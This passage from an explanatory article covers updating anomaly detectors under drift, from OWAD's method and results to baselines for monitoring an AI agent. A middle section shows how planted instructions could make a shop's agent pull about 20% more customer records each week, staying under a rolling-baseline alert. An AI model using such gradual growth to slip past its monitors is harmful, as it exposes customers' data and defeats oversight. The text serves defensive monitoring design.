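If there is a shift, the third step selects examples that explain it. OWAD gives every old and new example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights with three aims: the selected examples together should reproduce the new histogram, few of them should be new, and each weight should be close to 0 or 1. People label only the selected new examples and remove any anomalies. Old examples with low weights represent behaviour that is no longer normal.

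At the shop, this step would ideally keep most old refund sessions, drop those that no longer occur and select a few warranty claims for review. However, OWAD matches scores, not the content of traces. A refund and a warranty claim with the same score count the same in the histogram, so the selection could leave out an important new kind of session or an attack with an ordinary score.

The last step updates the detector on the selected examples. OWAD adds a penalty to the usual training loss L:

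L′ = L + λ Σ_i Ω_i (θ′_i − θ_i)²

Here θ_i is a parameter of the old network, θ′_i is its new value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ω_i measures how much the parameter matters for old behaviour that is still normal. The update can therefore change parameters that matter only for outdated behaviour, while leaving the others mostly unchanged.

### How well OWAD worked

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on Kyoto network traffic, login records and 214 days of supercomputer logs. The table shows the supercomputer results. They updated each detector once, at the first test date, using labels for at most 30% of the new data. They then tested it on separate data from that date and from two later dates. The last date is the third test in the table.

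| Method | False alarms, first test | Missed anomalies, first test | F1, first test | False alarms, third test | Missed anomalies, third test | F1, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 | 6,585 | 39 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 | 6,213 | 28 | 0.43 |
| Retraining on examples chosen by Transcendent | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 | 3,237 | 106 | 0.58 |
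| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 | 2,519 | 35 | 0.65 |

OWAD reduced false alarms by 38% at the first test and 62% at the third, and missed slightly fewer anomalies. Updating the detector with the examples Transcendent chose reduced false alarms almost as much at first, but the detector missed four times as many anomalies as it did without an update. Ordinary retraining helped little with so few labels.

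Even with the update, OWAD's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.65 by the third test. When Han and colleagues delayed the update until the second test date, the score at the third test was lower still, below 0.45.

OWAD's advantage over ordinary retraining was smaller on network traffic. Its AUROC was 0.88 on traffic from 2011 and 0.75 on traffic from 2013, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for ordinary retraining. Han and colleagues consider it sufficient to label 10% of the new traffic, but that is still 5,000 connections a year.

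They also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese electricity company's control system. The table gives the number of false alarms on three devices. OWAD detected no shift on device A and updated the detectors for B and C in week 9.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
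| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed 91% of the false alarms on device B and 97% on device C. An operator needed about half an hour to label and explain roughly 200 logs for one device. These results are the strongest evidence here that a few labels can repair a detector in real use, but they cover only false alarms. The company had no record of the true anomalies, so Han and colleagues couldn't measure whether the updated detectors missed more of them. They also left OWAD's resistance to attackers and wrong labels for future work.

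### Updates without human labels

Later systems are designed to work without human labels. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) build on OWAD in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, but let the detector label the new data. The detector represents each connection as a vector and measures its similarity to the average normal connection. They fit one bell curve to the similarities of known normal traffic and another to those of known attacks. The detector then gives each new connection the label of whichever curve makes its similarity more likely.

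The system then tests for a shift and selects examples much as OWAD does. During the update, it uses distillation to preserve the similarities between pairs of examples, so that the new network still treats connections as similar if the old one did.

Mousavipour and colleagues report an F1 score up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's, but their detailed results compare labelling methods, not the complete systems. One of the datasets is also a weak test of real change, because 98% of its normal connections from 2019 are synthetic. The researchers generated them to balance a collection that was almost entirely attacks.

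*OMLog* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to software logs. It updates its detector only if a new batch contains an unknown type of event or differs enough from earlier data. This saves computing time, since 62% of the supercomputer batches studied had not shifted noticeably from the previous one. The detector trains on sequences that a second model classifies as normal, using details such as the time, component and severity of each log entry.

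Both systems use old knowledge to decide which new behaviour is safe to learn. If the labelling model labels an attack as normal, the next update trains the detector to treat it as normal. After each such update, a slightly more unusual attack can also pass as normal.

### How updates absorb harmful change

Even a simple baseline can come to treat an attack as normal. Suppose the shop counts how many customer records its agent retrieves each week and raises an alert if the count rises more than 50% from the previous week. An attacker plants instructions that make the agent retrieve a few more records each time, so the total grows by 20% a week, which is too little to trigger the alert.

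| Week | Records retrieved | Rise over previous week | Rise over week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 1,200 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 20% | 73% |
| 6 | 2,986 | 20% | 199% |
| 12 | 8,916 | 20% | 792% |

The weekly baseline never triggers an alert, although the agent retrieves almost nine times as many records after twelve weeks. A baseline fixed in week 0 triggers one in week 3.

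A longer rolling window slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. If the shop compared each week with the average of the previous four, steady weekly growth of 20% would eventually trigger an alert, but growth of 18% would not. At 18%, the number of records would still reach seven times its starting level after twelve weeks.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact threshold, since slower growth is less likely to trigger an alert. Harmless growth can produce the same numbers, for instance if the shop has 20% more customers each week. Counting records per session would remove much of the effect of extra customers, but a gradual rise in that figure could still come from more complex tickets or an attack.

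### Fixed references and reviewed updates

One option is to keep a fixed reference alongside the rolling baseline. Sharif (2026) proposes something similar in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document for a possible internet standard. The draft requires a short-term and a long-term baseline, and recommends 24 hours for the first and 90 days for the second. A large difference between the two should raise an alert.

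A long-term baseline can miss a gradual attack if it also moves. If it always covers the last 90 days, for example, an attacker can increase the number of retrieved records by 6% a week and stay less than 50% above the average. After a year, the number would be about 20 times its starting value. Only a baseline that stays fixed until someone approves a new one prevents this.

Harmless changes also accumulate, and AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. The shop can therefore use the rolling baseline to find sudden changes and the fixed one to decide when a person should review gradual ones. After an alert from the fixed baseline, the reviewer would investigate the whole trend instead of reviewing every session separately.

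Sharif also suggests comparing each agent with a group of agents that do similar work. An attacker who slowly changes one agent's baseline would not change the group's. This comparison helps less if all the agents receive the same planted text or switch to the same new language model.

People can also review new sessions before the detector learns from them. If 0.1% of the sessions are attacks, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including an attack, so the shop should also examine the sessions that would change the detector most. For Dang's Praetor, these are the call sequences that an update would newly allow.

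The shop should also run each updated detector on a regression set that includes stored hijacks. If the old version caught 90 of 100 hijacks and the new one catches 60, the update has probably made harmful behaviour look normal. The shop can then return to the old version while it looks for the cause.

### Updates tied to releases

A record of planned changes helps the owner decide when a new baseline is justified. Sharif's draft requires a signed event whenever someone deploys new code, updates a component or changes the model version. If behaviour changes abruptly without such an event, the monitoring system should raise an alert. The signature makes it harder for an attacker to disguise an unauthorised change as a planned one.

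AWS similarly recommends showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard. It also suggests investigating slow responses automatically, sending unusual tool choices to a person, and escalating possible security problems immediately.

Both documents give recommendations but report no measurements of their effect. Sharif's draft has a single author and expires on 17 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

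In Han and colleagues' trial at the electricity company, the order in which services started on device C changed after a system update in about week 9. A signed event recording the update would have given the operator a likely cause at once. A release record would probably not have explained the shift on device B, which came from a large change in the number of users and in their use of file transfers, because there would have been no release to record.

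Before a planned change of language model, the shop could run stored tickets through the new model and review the resulting traces. It could then start a separate baseline for the new version and keep the old baseline in case it has to switch back. If the provider changes the model without notice, the shop has to detect the change from the traces.

A release can also hide an attack. If planted instructions start hijacking sessions in the same week that a new model arrives, the shop may attribute every change to the model and include the hijacked sessions in its new baseline. The signature confirms who made the release but doesn't show that the resulting behaviour is harmless. Sharif acknowledges that behavioural baselines also can't reveal an agent that was malicious from the start and never departs from its usual behaviour, so the owner has to check the model and its components before deployment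 as well.
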